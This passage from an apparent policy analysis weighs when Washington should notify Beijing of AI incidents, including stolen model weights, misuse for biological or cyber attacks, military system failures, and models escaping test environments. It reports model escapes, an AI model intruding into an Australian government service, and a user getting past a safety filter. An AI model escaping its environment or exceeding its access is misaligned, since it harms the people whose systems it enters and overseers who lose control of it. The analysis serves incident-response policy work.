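| A model escapes its test environment but not the company's own network | "Do not put package relays on test networks." | At the next routine meeting |
| A crewless American ship turns toward a Chinese vessel before its operator regains control | "Nobody ordered our ship's turn at 14:05. An operator now has control of it." | At once |

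The earlier decision rule still applies, so a government should send a message if the harm it averts and the reports it gets in return outweigh the information it reveals and the diplomatic damage.

### Theft of a model's weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a full copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The best reason to warn Beijing is that the thieves may try a Chinese laboratory next and then use a stolen model against targets in both countries. The protocol that Bessent described in May was also meant to keep powerful models from such people, so the two governments have a stated common interest. The message has little downside because it doesn't mention the model, and the embarrassment is limited because the company is a victim.

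The best reason not to warn China about a theft of model weights is that the thieves may work for Beijing. American officials worry about Chinese spies stealing weights at least as much as they worry about criminals doing so, and leaked files from i-Soon show that Chinese security agencies have used private hackers. Such a group would learn from a warning that the Americans had noticed it. Elmgren and Koh exclude attacks that clearly came from a government, but investigators may need weeks to find out who was responsible, and by then the warning could be useless.

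Whether Washington should send the warning depends on how likely the thieves are to be working for Beijing. Suppose the warning would avert harm worth 3 on the scale used earlier, but would itself do harm worth 1 if the thieves are ordinary criminals and 6 if they work for Beijing. With a 20% chance that they work for Beijing, the expected harm from sending it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, so Washington should send it. Staying silent is better only if the chance is above 40%.

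A completed theft would be an incident rather than a near-miss, and the message would have to reveal more because Chinese defenders would need some idea of what the stolen model could do.

### Misuse for a biological or cyber attack

An epidemic would not stop at a border, so reporting a near-miss could avert enormous harm. A user whom one company cuts off can also move to another company's model. China's AI safety framework lists misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. The United States has expertise to offer: American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for dangerous knowledge since 2024 and helped the company develop a filter for nuclear topics. The Frontier Model Forum is sharing the method behind that filter, but it has no Chinese members.

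However, a report that explains how the user got past the filter also shows others how to do it, and one that says which step the model helped with reveals a dangerous ability. The message in the table avoids both problems but may not achieve much. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and their developers keep no logs of what people do with copies on their own computers, so they could use the warning only when testing the next version. Biology is also more political than it looks. The White House website has a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19", which is likely to make Beijing less willing to discuss laboratory safety.

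The case for notification is weaker when AI is misused for hacking. The two countries run much of the same software, so a warning about a criminal campaign could help both. But each government also hacks the other. After Shenzhen, Bessent described "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. An American warning about an AI-assisted attack might reach the people responsible for it, and would show them what American defenders can detect. Washington should probably limit such warnings to ordinary crime, such as ransom demands, and wait until a patch is available. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced good results, so police already have some practice working together on such crime.

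### Loss of control with effects abroad

This is the strongest case for notification, and an OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian government service in June 2026 came close to it. The service held health insurance statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack.

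The strongest objection is that the sender would be admitting a near-miss and Beijing may still not believe it. Beijing could demand the test logs as proof, and those would reveal everything the short message left out. A government whose hackers were caught could also blame a runaway model, and a record of honest notices would make that lie more believable.

If nobody in China has noticed the model, the United States may prefer to say nothing. In the earlier military example, a notice lowered Chinese commanders' estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 30% to 12.5%. Suppose each percentage point of suspicion does the United States 0.5 units of harm. The notice then prevents 17.5 × 0.5 = 8.75 units of harm if China has seen the traffic and none if it hasn't. If sending the notice does 3 units of harm, it is worth sending when the chance that China has seen the traffic is above 3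 / 8.75, or about 34%. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, because telling China about an intrusion it hadn't noticed would arouse some suspicion.

This calculation leaves out the chance that the company is wrong about having stopped the model. If a copy is still running, only the network's owner can find it, and the owner won't look unless told. That is a good reason to send the notice even when detection seems unlikely.

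### Loss of control inside a laboratory

Escapes that never leave the company are probably the most common of the five and the most useful to engineers. If the rival isn't warned, a similar escape from one of its laboratories might reach the open internet. The hypothetical forty-minute escape also belongs in this category if the outside network was American, since only the company knew about it.

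But there is no urgent reason to tell anyone. The rival can't see the event, so silence creates no misunderstanding. Silence could harm the sender only indirectly, if a later failure abroad had effects across the border. Reporting the event could also reveal a new capability. A cautious government would therefore keep quiet, which a voluntary channel would allow.

A government can still share the lesson without presenting it as an incident report. Bessent expects the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing models before release, and keeping package relays off test networks is one such practice. American officials could include it in a list of 20 recommendations, some from near-misses and others from ordinary engineering, so that Chinese analysts could not tell which were which. This would remove most of the harm from revealing capability and nearly all of the embarrassment. But engineers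 might ignore advice that came without reasons, and if every useful lesson went into such lists, neither government would learn how often the other's models escape.

An official notice would add little when the developer soon publishes a technical account, as OpenAI did after its escape of September 20.

### Failure in a military system

The possible harm here is a war, so even a small chance of preventing one could justify a notice. If a crewless US ship turns toward a Chinese vessel, the Chinese captain sees the turn and may have only minutes to decide what it means. Telling him that nobody ordered it would reveal that the ship's software failed, but nothing else about the ship that he can't already see.

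That exception is the main argument against sending the notice. A navy that learns what makes its rival's ships lose control may try to make it happen again. The Shenzhen understanding adds a political risk. If the leaders have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, a notice that a ship acted without orders is close to an admission that the United States broke the agreement. The vaguer the agreement, the easier it is for the recipient to claim a violation. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that a promptly reported malfunction is not a violation.

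The case for reporting a failure is weaker when the other side can't see it. Suppose an AI system misreads radar data and recommends a strike on a Chinese base, and an officer rejects the recommendation. The officer has done what the understanding calls for, and Beijing would learn little from a report except how to fool the system. American law might also forbid the disclosure. The Pentagon could instead publish a general lesson about officers trusting such recommendations too readily, as it did after the Patriot accidents in 2003.

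The institute's two proposals handle military failures differently. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the defense channels for physical systems, which makes sense because naval officers understand each other's maneuvers. Elmgren and Koh would keep their channel civilian because military contacts are the most likely to break down. Either government could send a notice about a ship through both channels at once. If China had suspended the defense line in a dispute over Taiwan, the civilian message might be the only one to arrive, and its recipient would need the authority to wake a naval commander.
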